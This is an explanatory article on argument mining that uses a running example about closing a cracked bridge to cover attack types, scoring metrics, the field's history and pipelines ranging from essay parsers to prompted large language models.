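# From detecting arguments to reasoning with them: argument mining as a first step toward systems that argue

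## What is argument mining, and what would it mean for a machine to argue?

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of argument structure from text in ordinary language. Given an essay, a court judgment or an online debate, a program marks which parts of the text state a position, which give reasons, and which reasons bear on which positions. The field belongs to natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A related field, opinion mining, detects whether a text is for or against something. According to the survey *Argument Mining* (Lawrence and Reed, 2019), opinion mining shows what people think, while argument structure also shows why they think it.

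The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes argument as a product, a structure in which some parts support another, from argumentation as an activity, in which people give and demand reasons because they doubt or disagree. Argument mining deals with the product, but a machine that argues would have to take part in the activity, which requires much more.

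In the product sense, an argument consists of a claim put forward for acceptance and one or more premises that give reasons for it. (Philosophers usually call the claim the conclusion.) Walton (2009), in *Argumentation Theory*, adds that somebody must doubt the claim in an argument, whereas both sides already accept it in an explanation. For example, "The bridge is shut because engineers found cracks" explains a known fact, while "The city should shut the bridge because engineers found cracks" argues for a disputed claim. Both sentences use "because", so a program that only searches for such words will pick up explanations along with arguments.

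### The parts of an argument

Take four statements from a letter to a city council:

1. The city should close the old bridge.
2. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports.
3. The cracks were repaired in spring.
4. Nobody has inspected the repair.

Each statement is a component, a stretch of text that plays a part in an argument. Statement (1) is the main claim, the one the whole letter is about. The other three are premises in a broad sense that includes reasons against something as well as reasons for it. A relation is a directed link from one component to another, labeled "support" or "attack". An argument graph shows components as points and relations as arrows.

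The correct graph for the letter has three arrows. A support arrow runs from the cracks (2) to the closure (1). An attack arrow runs from the repair (3) to that support arrow, and another runs from the missing inspection (4) to the first attack arrow. Both attack arrows point at other arrows because they dispute whether a statement is a good reason, not whether it is true. Somebody who brings up the repair accepts that engineers found cracks and does not claim that the bridge should stay open. The repair only makes the old finding a poor reason for closing it. Similarly, the missing inspection does not contradict the statement that somebody repaired the cracks, but it is a reason not to rely on the repair.

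ASPIC+, a widely used formal system for building arguments out of premises and rules, has three kinds of attack (*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, 2018). An undermining attack contradicts a premise, as in "the engineers mistook old paint for cracks." A rebutting attack contradicts the claim, as in "the city should keep the bridge open, because ambulances have no other way across." An undercut attacks the step from premise to claim without contradicting either. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The reply "the sprinkler ran overnight" accepts that the lawn is wet but blocks the inference.

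The distinction matters when a system has to decide which arguments to accept. Lawrence and Reed explain that an undercut removes a reason for believing the claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite. The repair leaves open whether to close the bridge, while the point about ambulances favours one answer. In the version of ASPIC+ that *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses, a rebutting or undermining attack fails if the attacking argument ranks below its target, but an undercut succeeds regardless of ranking.

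Premises also combine in different ways. Suppose the letter added that a new bridge upstream can carry all the traffic. That would be a second reason for closing the old one, and it would still be a reason if the engineers had mistaken paint for cracks. Premises that support a claim independently are convergent. Suppose instead that the letter added "a bridge with cracked supports is unsafe." This premise and the engineers' finding each give little support for closing the bridge without the other. Premises that depend on each other in this way are linked. Arguments can also form chains, when the claim of one is a premise of the next.

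The distinction between linked and convergent premises is less firm than textbook cases suggest. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), which traces the distinction to the philosopher Stephen Thomas in 1977, holds that for a given argument there may be no fact about which kind of premises it has. If so, two careful readers can draw different graphs of the same text without either being wrong, which is a problem for grading a program against a single right answer.

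The sentence about cracked supports being unsafe is not in the letter, because the writer took it for granted. An argument with an unstated premise or claim is an enthymeme, although some authors, including Lawrence and Reed, use the word for the missing premise itself. Filling the gap can change the rest of the graph. The writer also assumed that the cracks are still there. If an analyst adds that assumption as a premise, the repair contradicts it directly, and what was an undercut becomes an attack on a premise. Whether an attack counts as an undercut therefore depends partly on how much of the argument the analyst has spelled out.

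Some graph formats don't allow an arrow to end on another arrow. Pirozelli and colleagues work around this by placing an extra, empty point in the middle of an inference, so that an undercut can attach there. Other schemes allow only links between statements. The annotation instructions for *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of Swiss texts in several languages, require every claim to support or attack the main claim, and every premise to support or attack one particular claim. An annotator who followed those rules could record the repair only as an attack on a statement. A program could therefore reproduce such annotations perfectly without ever producing the correct graph of the bridge letter.

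"Argument graph" can also mean a graph in which each node is a whole argument, premises and claim together, as in *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017). Argumentation frameworks, the formal models for working out which arguments can be accepted, usually take this form. A mined graph of single statements needs some conversion before such a model can use it.

### How researchers score a mining program

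To test a program, researchers compare its output with graphs that people have drawn for the same texts. Suppose annotators marked 20 relations in a council report. The program outputs 16, and 12 of those match. Precision is the share of the program's output that is correct: 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the annotators' relations that the program found: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

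F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't score well by outputting very few relations. A program that output a single relation, and got it right, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is above 0.5, but the F1 is below 0.1.

When a task has several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the results, which gives macro F1, so that good results on a common label don't hide failure on a rare one. One widely used collection of 402 student essays contains, by Lawrence and Reed's count, 3,613 support relations and only 219 attacks. A program that labelled all of them "support" would be right 94 per cent of the time. Its F1 would be 0.97 for support and zero for attack, so its macro F1 would be about 0.49. Macro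 F1 is therefore a better measure than accuracy for a system that is supposed to notice objections.

A score also depends on what counts as a match. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for language models, counts a stretch of text as correct only if it exactly matches the annotators' version. A program that returned "engineers found cracks" where the annotators had marked "engineers found cracks in two of its supports" would score nothing, although most readers would say it had found the premise.

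All of these scores treat the human annotation as the truth, so it matters how far annotators agree with each other. The usual measure is kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say two annotators label 100 links. Each uses "support" 80 times and "attack" 20 times, and they give the same label to 84 links. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 links (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On a common scale, which Lawrence and Reed reproduce, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

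Kappa can mislead when one label dominates, as "support" does in the student essays. If two annotators each label 95 links "support" and five "attack", and they agree on 92 of the 100, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.16, which counts as slight on the scale. Pirozelli and colleagues left kappa out of their own evaluation because their scores were similarly lopsided. A low kappa still carries some information about rare labels, though, since the annotators in this example agreed on only one attack.

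### What arguing takes

A program with a perfect score on all these measures would draw the same graphs people draw. Arguing takes at least six abilities, and the bridge letter requires each in a different way.

| Ability | What it involves for the bridge letter |
|---|---|
| Detecting structure | Finding the four statements and the three arrows |
| Completing structure | Adding what the writer took for granted, such as the danger of cracked supports |
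| Computing what follows | Working out whether the case for closure stands, given the repair and the missing inspection |
| Judging quality | Deciding whether cracks in two supports are a good enough reason to close a bridge |
| Producing arguments | Offering a new reason, such as the traffic capacity of a bridge upstream |
| Answering an opponent | Replying when a council member says that the repair firm checked its own work |

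The boundaries are partly a matter of convenience, and researchers draw them in different places. Walton names four tasks: identifying an argument, analysing it for missing parts, evaluating it, and inventing new ones. Atkinson and colleagues describe five layers, including a dialogue layer, which has rules about who may say what at each turn, and a rhetorical layer, in which a speaker fits an argument to an audience. Lists of this kind leave out some of what people do when they argue. Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and Garcia-Fornes, in *An introduction to computational argumentation research from a human argumentation perspective*, point to emotions, values and social setting, which computational work often omits.

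Argument mining supplies the first ability. Some recent systems also attempt part of the second. For example, Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that prompts a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, to propose the premises a writer left out. But the field mostly measures detection when it evaluates argument mining. The two standard collections on which they compared their system with earlier work have no labels for unstated premises, so they switched that step off for the comparison.

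The other abilities have their own tests and tools. Ajjour and colleagues gathered 46 tasks from earlier computational argumentation research, and 16 of them are mining tasks. The rest cover comparing viewpoints, rating quality, spotting fallacies and generating text. None tests whether a model can work out which arguments in a graph survive the attacks on them, which is done by separate programs called solvers. The counterargument tasks require only one reply, and no opponent responds to it. Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, treat mining, solvers and dialogue as separate technologies, with mining as a source of structured data for the formal models.

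A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A solver can return a verdict on the bridge from a graph that a person typed in, without processing the letter, and a language model can write a fluent reply to the letter without being given a graph. An autonomous argumentative system, one that finds, builds, weighs and exchanges arguments without anyone supplying the structure, would need all six abilities to work on each other's results.

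## Why was detecting arguments thought to be the first step?

Computer scientists had formal ways to reason about arguments well before they could detect arguments in text. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a formal model for deciding which of a set of conflicting arguments can be accepted together, and a large literature followed. Such a model needs a list of arguments and a list of the attacks among them, and someone has to supply both. Three decades later, Pirozelli and colleagues still describe formal models this way. They add that researchers often pursue formal models and argument mining separately, which leaves a gap between the two.

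For years people filled the gap by hand. Lawrence and Reed give the example of Robert Horn, who worked with a team for more than 7,000 hours to map the debate over whether computers can think. In 2007 the largest collection of analysed arguments, made at the University of Dundee, held about 500. Rahwan, Zablith and Reed (2007), in *Laying the Foundations for a World Wide Argument Web*, called such analysis "difficult, slow and often disputable". More money would have helped with the difficulty and slowness, but not with the disagreements between analysts.

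Researchers tried two ways around the shortage that year, and Chris Reed of Dundee co-authored work on both. One was to have people enter their arguments in structured form from the start, and the other was to have a program do the analysis.

### The Argument Web

Rahwan and colleagues wanted a web of linked arguments. In their example, a user asks for every argument that supports the Iraq war by citing expert assessments that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The results are ranked by strength, which depends on the number and quality of the arguments for and against each one. One result is a blog post that links to a CIA report. The user looks up objections to the report, finds the claim that CIA experts are biased, and follows a link to a BBC article with historical examples.

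A web like this needs a common way of storing arguments. Rahwan and colleagues built on the Argument Interchange Format, which *Towards an Argument Interchange Format* (Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues, 2006) had proposed a few months earlier. The format has two kinds of node. Information nodes hold statements, and scheme nodes hold the inference, conflict or preference that links one item to another. No arrow may run directly between two statements, so every link between them passes through a scheme node that gives its type.

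In this format, the engineers' finding from the bridge letter leads to an inference node, which leads to the claim that the city should close the bridge. The repair leads to a conflict node that points at the inference node. The missing inspection leads to a second conflict node, which points at the first. The format can therefore represent the whole graph, including both attacks on arrows, which some annotation schemes cannot record. Rahwan and colleagues also extended the format so that a scheme node could name a pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion, and the query about Iraq depends on that label.

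Under the plan, users would create the structured arguments themselves, "avoiding the need for analysis entirely", so argument mining was not involved. A pilot system called ArgDF let users enter arguments, attack parts of existing ones and reuse parts in new ones. So in 2007, at least one serious proposal for large-scale computer support of argument did not begin with detection.

### From legal sentences to reasoning engines

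Work on automatic analysis began with lawyers, who spend much of their time searching for arguments they can use. In *Automatic Detection of Arguments in Legal Texts*, Moens, Boiy and colleagues used the Dundee collection to train a program to sort single sentences into those that contain an argument and those that don't. They had 1,899 of each, so guessing would have been right half the time. Using a ready-made list of words and phrases such as "but" and "consequently" raised accuracy only to 58 per cent. The best result, 73.75 per cent, came from combining pairs of words in the sentence with its verbs and a few simple statistics, such as its length. Accuracy was lowest on court judgments, at about 66 per cent, though they had only 138 sentences of that type.

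This program did not separate claims from premises or link one sentence to another. Moens and colleagues described their experiments as "a first step" toward the modest goal of sorting legal arguments by type and displaying them so that lawyers could search them. They also expected the structure to help programs that reason from past cases. But they warned that some arguments are implicit, and that interpreting them correctly takes outside knowledge of custom, history and the purpose of the law.

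Two years later, in *Argumentation Mining*, Mochales Palau and Moens took on the larger task of detecting all the arguments in a document, the structure inside each and the relations between them. They wanted this partly for software agents that need arguments to settle conflicts between their views, and for question-answering systems that have to explain why somebody took a decision. Their experiments tested whether a program could find the units and the structure. They also judged that no existing formalism met all the needs of free text. The formal models needed input, but nobody had shown that ordinary writing would fit them.

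In *Natural Language Arguments* (2012), Cabrio and Villata used a language program to judge whether a typical reader would infer one text from another or see a contradiction between them. They treated an inference as support and a contradiction as an attack, and passed the resulting graph to a Dung-style formal model. One of their debates, from the website Debatepedia, was about whether making internet access a right only benefits society. One participant argued that the internet delivers freedom of speech. Another objected that it matters less than real rights, such as freedom from slavery. A third answered that computers and phones help poor villages find water and sell crops. The model accepted every argument except the objection, so the original claim stood.

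The example shows what people hoped to gain from mining, but much of the work was done by hand. Debatepedia's users had already separated the arguments and marked them as pro or con, and Cabrio and Villata chose which ones to pair. The program only had to label each pair.

Lippi and Torroni (2015), in *Argumentation Mining*, then made reasoning the purpose of the whole field. In their survey, the main goal of mining is to provide structured data for "computational models of argument and reasoning engines". *Five Years of Argument Mining* (2018), also by Cabrio and Villata, calls this the final goal. Lippi and Torroni also thought mining "could be the next breakthrough" toward machines that reason like people, although no system they knew of covered every stage of mining. Attempts to build such machines had long been held back by the work of putting knowledge into structured form. People have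 already written down an enormous number of arguments, so a program that could extract them might avoid that work. It could then reason from them logically to produce new arguments and new knowledge. IBM was by then funding a large project with argument mining at its core, which later produced the debating system Project Debater.

Lippi and Torroni also expected mining to help build the Argument Web. *The Evolution of Argumentation Mining* (Lytos, Lagkas and colleagues, 2019) lists several parts of it that existed by 2019, including a search interface for stored arguments, a program called TOAST that computes which arguments are acceptable, and a dialogue system in which people and software agents debate each other. Since there were already programs for evaluating and debating arguments, it was natural to see the supply of arguments as what was missing.

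In the same survey, Lytos and colleagues predict that successful interpretation, evaluation and classification of arguments "will eventually lead to human level reasoning machines". This goes further than saying that mining comes first, because it implies that success at these tasks is enough to produce such machines. Their definition of mining is also broader than the usual one, since it includes evaluating arguments as well as extracting them. There was little evidence for the forecast at the time. They describe the field as "premature", and they knew of only one tool that annotated arguments fully automatically. It found argumentative sentences and the boundaries of components, but it did not link them.

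### The case in four premises

None of these works sets out the case step by step. Put together, their reasons come to this argument:

1. A machine needs the structure of arguments in explicit form before it can reason with them.
2. Programs can recover that structure from ordinary text.
3. What they recover is what a reasoning program needs.
4. Developers can add the other abilities that arguing takes on top of it.

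The conclusion is that detecting arguments is the first step toward a machine that argues. Each premise could be false, and different evidence would count against each.

A solver needs an argument graph to run, but other systems that argue may not. Pirozelli and colleagues think that the free-form output of language models is no substitute for structured representations, because it can be inconsistent and hard to compare across documents. A system that argued just as well without a graph would be evidence against the need for one. A fair test would give one system the same debates twice, once as plain text and once with a correct graph added, and compare the results. Because fluent replies don't show that a system argues well, the test should also change the facts. In a debate about closing a bridge, for example, it could add that an independent engineer has now inspected the repair and found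 it sound, then check whether the system's view of the closure changes accordingly.

Low scores on unfamiliar kinds of text would count against the premise that programs can recover the structure of arguments from text, but better programs might raise those scores. Persistent disagreement among trained annotators would be a more serious problem, because a text may then have no single structure to recover. Early researchers had seen signs of such disagreement. Moens and colleagues noted that one text may allow several analyses, and Lippi and Torroni reported that first attempts to have large numbers of untrained people annotate arguments had failed.

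**Fit.** Researchers can test this premise without a mining program by giving a solver graphs that people have drawn and comparing its verdicts with those of careful readers. If the verdicts are poor even with these graphs, perfect mining would not help. Suppose an annotator has to record the bridge letter using only attacks on statements. The missing inspection then attacks the statement that the cracks were repaired. Nothing attacks the missing inspection, so a solver will accept it and reject the statement about the repair, although nobody in the letter denies that the cracks were repaired.

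Cabrio and Villata faced a related difficulty because researchers disagree about what support means in a formal model. They offered two treatments. In one, support has no effect on which arguments stand, and in the other, it creates additional attacks that can change the result. They could not determine from the language program's output which to choose. The meaning of a mined graph can also vary with its source. In *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) reviewed work on mining and found that annotation schemes differ substantially between fields such as law and politics. A reasoning program built for one scheme may need information that another leaves out.

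**Adding the rest.** This premise assumes that detection can come before the other abilities, so it would be weakened if detection turned out to depend on them. To see that the repair weakens the case for closing the bridge, a program needs to know that repairs usually make cracks less dangerous. A system also needs that kind of knowledge to fill in unstated premises and judge reasons. *What kind of Knowledge is needed in Computational Argumentation?* (2021) comes close to raising this concern. It predicts that mining will benefit from more knowledge about argumentation and the task at hand, which had already helped with assessing and generating arguments, and it identifies the lack of structured knowledge resources as a bottleneck for wider progress. Lippi and Torroni had hoped that mining would relieve that kind of shortage. If mining needs the resource it was supposed to supply, the two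 will have to develop together. The premise would also look doubtful if mining scores rose for years without any improvement in how well systems debate.

### Three readings of "first step"

How much of this argument has to be right depends on what "first step" means. It could mean that detection is logically necessary for arguing, which is plausible if detection means an ability. When a council member objects that the repair firm checked its own work, a relevant reply has to take account of what the objection is aimed at. But this ability need not be a separate stage that produces a graph first, since people answer objections without drawing one. The claim that such a stage is necessary is much stronger, and a single machine that argued competently without one would refute it.

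"First step" could also mean that building a mining program first takes less work or is more reliable than the alternatives. Lippi and Torroni's case is mostly of this kind, since it rests on how much work it takes to structure knowledge by hand. A single machine built another way would not refute it, because the claim is about how the routes compare, which can change as the technology does. In 2007 the main alternative was to ask people to enter the structure. Bhargava and colleagues describe recent systems in which a prompt to a language model replaces the separate stages of mining. They also point out that researchers use mined structure for other purposes, such as finding fallacies or predicting the outcome of debates. Those uses may justify building a mining program, but they don't show that it leads to a machine that argues.

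Finally, mining could be a historical forerunner, meaning that later arguing systems developed from its data and methods. This could be true even if those systems no longer have a mining stage, and it doesn't depend on any of the four premises. The evidence would be a record of what developers used. IBM's debating project is a good candidate, since Lippi and Torroni name mining as its core technology. For language models, someone would have to show that mining's annotated texts or methods contributed to their ability to argue, not just that mining came earlier.

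## How does a program turn a text into an argument graph?

Most mining programs divide the work into five stages, although newer ones often combine some of them. Suppose the bridge letter reads:

> I have crossed the old bridge every day for thirty years. The city should close it, because engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Admittedly, the cracks were repaired in spring, but nobody has inspected the repair.

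The program first separates argumentative text from the rest. It discards the opening sentence as background, though a reader who took that sentence as an appeal to local knowledge might keep it.

Next the program marks where each component starts and ends. A common method gives every word one of three labels: B if it begins a component, I if it is inside one, and O if it is outside. In the second sentence, "The" gets a B, "city should close it" gets I's, "because" gets an O, and "engineers" gets another B. Some programs skip this stage and treat each sentence as one component, as Lenz, Sahitaj and colleagues did in *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (2020). In the letter, that would put the proposed closure and the engineers' finding into the same component, so the program could not draw a support arrow between them.

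The third stage labels each component as a claim or a premise. Here the closure is the claim and the other three components are premises. The fourth stage decides which pairs are linked. Links have a direction, so four components make 12 ordered pairs, and most pairs in a real text have no link. The fifth stage labels each link as support or attack.

The correct graph of the letter has two attacks that point at arrows, but most programs can only link one statement to another. At best, they can produce a graph in which the finding supports the closure, the repair attacks the closure, and the missing inspection attacks the repair.

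Even that takes more than simple rules. Lenz and colleagues tried one rule that links every component to the main claim and another that links each premise to the nearest claim. The letter has only one claim, so both rules attach all three premises to it, and neither links the missing inspection to the repair. When their classifier had low confidence in whether a link was support or attack, the program chose support. This is reasonable because support is much more common, but it makes the program more likely to miss objections.

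### The essay parser

In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) described what they believed was the first program to cover all the stages. They trained it on 322 of the 402 student essays mentioned earlier and tested it on the other 80.

One model marks the components word by word. Then one classifier labels each component, and another decides which pairs within a paragraph are linked. Both classifiers rely on hand-picked clues, such as a component's position and the cue words near it. "Therefore" suggests that a conclusion follows, "because" suggests a premise, and "admittedly" suggests an objection. The link classifier also checks whether two components share a noun, as the finding and the repair share "cracks".

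Since the classifiers work separately, their results can conflict. A component labelled as a premise may have no link to anything, for example. An optimiser therefore chooses the set of links that best fits both results. For a paragraph with n components, let x(i,j) be 1 if the program keeps a link from component i to component j, and 0 if it doesn't. Each possible link has a weight w(i,j), and the optimiser solves this problem:

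maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i,j) × x(i,j)

subject to four constraints:

- Each component has at most one outgoing link: Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every i.
- There are at most n − 1 links, so at least one component has no outgoing link: Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ n − 1.
- No component links to itself: x(i,i) = 0.
- No path of links leads back to the component where it started.

The result is a tree, or several trees if the paragraph contains several arguments. The weights combine the two classifiers:

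w(i,j) = ½ r(i,j) + ¼ [s(j) − s(i)] + ¼ c(j)

Here r(i,j) is 1 if the link classifier predicted that link, and c(j) is 1 if the other classifier labelled j as a claim. The score s(i) measures how much a component looks like a claim from its links alone:

s(i) = (links into i − links out of i + n − 1) / (all predicted links + n − 1)

Suppose the link classifier reports four links in the bridge letter: from the finding to the closure, from the repair to the closure, and between the repair and the missing inspection in both directions. This can't be a tree, because the repair has two outgoing links and there is a loop. With the closure labelled as the claim, the weights are:

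| Possible link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Finding → closure | 0.86 |
| Repair → closure | 0.86 |
| Repair → missing inspection | 0.54 |
| Missing inspection → repair | 0.46 |
| Missing inspection → closure | 0.32 |

The link from the repair to the missing inspection has a higher weight than the reverse link, but keeping it would rule out the link from the repair to the closure. The highest total weight, 2.18, comes from linking the finding and the repair to the closure, and the missing inspection to the repair. The program then relabels the components to match the tree, so a component with no outgoing link becomes a claim and the rest become premises. A final classifier uses clues such as wording and position to label each link as support or attack.

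The optimiser can also add links that the classifier missed, though not always the right ones. If the classifier had found no link between the repair and the missing inspection, the weights would favour attaching the missing inspection directly to the closure, because two of the three parts of the formula favour links to claims. Stab and Gurevych found that their parser produced flatter structures than the annotators drew.

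A tree also cannot represent an argument in which one premise bears on two claims. Stab and Gurevych thought this restriction reasonable for essays, whose writers usually choose a position and then collect reasons for it. The only study they knew of on how often a premise supports several claims found this in about 5 per cent of arguments in political speeches. They left open whether trees would suit other kinds of text.

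### Joint neural models

Neural networks made most of the hand-chosen clues unnecessary. *End-to-end Argument Mining with Cross-corpora Multi-task Learning* (Morio, Ozaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built around Longformer, a language model that can read long texts. Longformer turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Four output layers use these numbers, and the first marks the components with B, I and O labels. The program then averages the numbers within each component, and the other three layers use the averages to classify the components, detect links between them and label the links.

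All four layers share Longformer, so training on one task can also change the input the others receive. For example, learning that "nobody has inspected the repair" answers the words before it could help the model find the boundary at "but". The later layers receive the correct component boundaries during training but depend on predicted ones in use, so a boundary mistake still affects them. Morio and colleagues did not require the output to be a tree, because some of their collections contain other kinds of graph.

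They also tried to get around a shortage of annotated text by training the model on five collections together, then training it further on the one they wanted it to handle. The labels differ between collections but often overlap in meaning. For example, "reason" in a set of consumer comments plays much the same role as "support" in the essays. This training helped most on the smallest collections.

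### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

A large language model can write out an argument's structure as text, so it needs no special output layers. Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025), in *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several open models for this, which means that they trained existing models further on annotated examples. The input is a text with numbered tags around its components. For the bridge letter, the output could be three lists:

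- **Component labels:** claim, premise, premise, premise
- **Linked pairs:** (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 3)
- **Link labels:** support, attack, attack

Any pair missing from the model's output counts as unlinked. If a list of labels is too short, a separate program fills the gaps with wrong answers, so missing labels count as errors. Cabessa and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each list. When they trained one model to produce all three lists, it did worse on the individual tasks, so combining stages does not always help.

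In this setup people have already done the first two stages, because the components arrive with tags around them. The same is true of much recent work. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, tested general language models only on labelling the relations between arguments. Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, converted 19 datasets into one format and trained a single model on eight tasks, which worked about as well as training a separate model for each. Each task involves classifying text that somebody has already selected, although the paper's subtitle calls the models "end-to-end". In the relation task, for example, the model is given a topic and two arguments and labels the pair "attack", "support" or "no relation". Savingy and Yun also balanced the training examples so that each label was equally common, whereas the labels are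 far from balanced among the pairs in an ordinary text.

*Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing stages. Its models copy a plain text and insert tags around each claim and premise, so they find, delimit and label the components in one pass. However, a model may change the wording as it copies. If it writes that the cracks "were fixed in spring" where the letter uses different words, it may have found the right component, but its output no longer matches the letter. The researchers suggest restricting the model at each step to the next word of the source or a valid tag, though they had not yet tried this.

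They also found that fine-tuning worked far better than prompting, in which a model receives instructions and perhaps an example but no further training. However, the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and they deliberately left out bigger ones, so their result is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do with a prompt alone.

### A system built from prompts

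Pirozelli and colleagues used larger models, including GPT-5, without fine-tuning them. They believe language models still struggle to mine a text in one pass, partly because the models often fail to keep a long structure consistent. The team therefore divided the work into a series of narrow prompts.

The model first lists the components of the text. It can then merge components that make the same point and rewrite each one so it makes sense on its own. For example, "The city should close it" becomes "The city should close the old bridge." The model then picks out the main conclusion, which here is that the city should close the bridge.

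The search for premises starts at the conclusion. Each prompt contains the whole text, the list of components and the current target, and the model returns the components that support or attack that target. Suppose it returns the finding as support and the repair as an attack. Both go into a queue. The system takes the finding as its next target, and the model returns nothing. It then takes the repair, and the model returns the missing inspection as an attack. This is a breadth-first search because it handles everything directly below the conclusion before going a level deeper. It needs at most one prompt per component, which makes four for the letter, while a program that classifies pairs has to consider 12.

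At each step the model may choose premises only from components the search has not yet visited. A component above the target in the graph, or on the same level, therefore cannot become its premise, and no chain of reasons can loop back to its start. Pirozelli and colleagues forbid loops because a premise needs justification that doesn't depend on the conclusion it supports.

Ruling out loops is sensible for good arguments, but people also make circular ones. Someone might cite a repair firm's report as evidence that the firm is reliable, then argue that the report can be trusted because the firm is reliable. A graph without loops can't show this circularity. It also can't show two claims that attack each other, such as "close the bridge" and "keep it open", although argumentation frameworks allow such pairs.

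The restriction also makes early mistakes hard to undo. If the model's first answer includes all three premises, the missing inspection ends up on the same level as the repair and can no longer attack it. The missing inspection becomes a separate reason for closing the bridge, and no later step checks for the lost link.

The system looks for components that the search never reached. If the model had returned nothing for the repair, the missing inspection would be left over, and the system would use another prompt to ask the model where it belongs. Leftover components can also attach to one another. If that creates a loop, the system merges them into one component and tries again. When Pirozelli and colleagues compared their system with earlier work, they allowed loops, because merging would have changed the components they were being scored on.

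Next, the program sorts premises into linked and convergent. Arrows from linked premises run to an empty node, and a single arrow runs from that node to the conclusion. The program can then add unstated premises.

The system then checks whether each attack is an undercut. For the repair's attack on the closure, the model receives the links that involve the closure, including the support from the finding. If the model classifies the repair as targeting that support link, the system redirects the attack to an empty point on the link. This recovers the first of the letter's two undercuts. The second is less certain, because the missing inspection undercuts an attack, and Pirozelli and colleagues give only support links as examples for this check. The missing inspection might stay attached to the statement about the repair.

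An optional last step deletes a direct arrow between two components if a longer path already connects them. This makes the diagram easier to read, but a premise can support a conclusion both directly and through another premise, and in that case the step deletes an arrow that represents real support. The output also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent, which would require a way to judge coherence.

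### What counts as an argument

All these programs look for the kind of structure that their designers or annotators chose, and those choices vary widely. For a review of the field, Bhargava and colleagues searched two research databases, used GPT-4 to screen 384 abstracts, and analysed the 164 works that seemed to fit best. Some of these works start from a theory of argument, such as Douglas Walton's catalogue of common patterns of reasoning. Others start from signals in the text, such as cue words, and some combine the two. Their units range from single words to sentences. Many use support and attack as relations, but others include rephrasing, questioning or acknowledging what someone said. Bhargava and colleagues don't count how many works made each choice, so their review shows the range of designs better than what is typical.

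The five collections that Morio and colleagues used differ in similar ways:

| Texts | Component labels | Link labels |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | major claim, claim, premise | support, attack |
| Short texts written for research ("microtexts") | proponent, opponent | support, example, rebuttal, undercut, addition |
| Consumer comments on debt collection | fact, testimony, reference, value, policy | reason, evidence |
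| Abstracts of medical trials | major claim, claim, evidence | support, attack, partial attack |
| Scientific abstracts | proposal, assertion, result, observation, means, description | support, attack, detail, addition, sequence |

The essays and medical abstracts leave non-argumentative text unmarked. The other three collections divide all or nearly all of each text into components, so the sentence about crossing the bridge for thirty years would probably become a component. The scheme for consumer comments has no label for attacks. A program trained only on those comments could link the engineers' finding to the closure, but it could not record that the repair is an objection.

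Only the microtexts have a label for undercuts. Savingy and Yun reproduce a microtext about recycling in Berlin. Its writer concedes that sorting rubbish is annoying, which counts against the claim that Berliners should become pioneers in waste separation, but replies that Germany produces far too much rubbish. In the annotated graph, this reply attacks the arrow from the annoyance to the claim rather than the annoyance itself, just as the missing inspection should attack the arrow from the repair. Although the microtexts are among its training data, Savingy and Yun's relation task can't represent an attack on an arrow, because it only links one argument to another.

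## How reliable is the structure that programs extract?

If careful annotators often disagree about a link, a program that misses it has not clearly made a mistake, so we should first look at how much people agree.

### How far people agree

Three annotators independently marked up 80 of the 402 student essays, following 31 pages of instructions. They decided which sentences contained each kind of component. Then, given a common set of components, they decided which pairs within a paragraph to link. The kappa in this table is a version for more than two annotators.

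| Decision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a major claim? | 97.9% | 0.88 |
| Does it contain a claim? | 88.9% | 0.64 |
| Does it contain a premise? | 91.6% | 0.83 |
| Does one component support the other? | 92.3% | 0.71 |
| Does one component attack the other? | 99.6% | 0.74 |

All five values count as substantial or better on the scale given earlier. The lowest is for claims, which the annotators often confused with premises. When one annotator marked a claim in a sentence, there was a 31 per cent chance that another marked a premise there instead.

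The reassuring values for relations partly reflect the pairs with no link, which made up about 80 per cent of the total and on which the annotators mostly agreed. When one annotator drew a support link, the chance that another drew it too was only 61 per cent. In nearly all the other cases, the second annotator drew no link. Annotators confused support with attack much less often. They also agreed less about what a premise supported or attacked when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of reasons.

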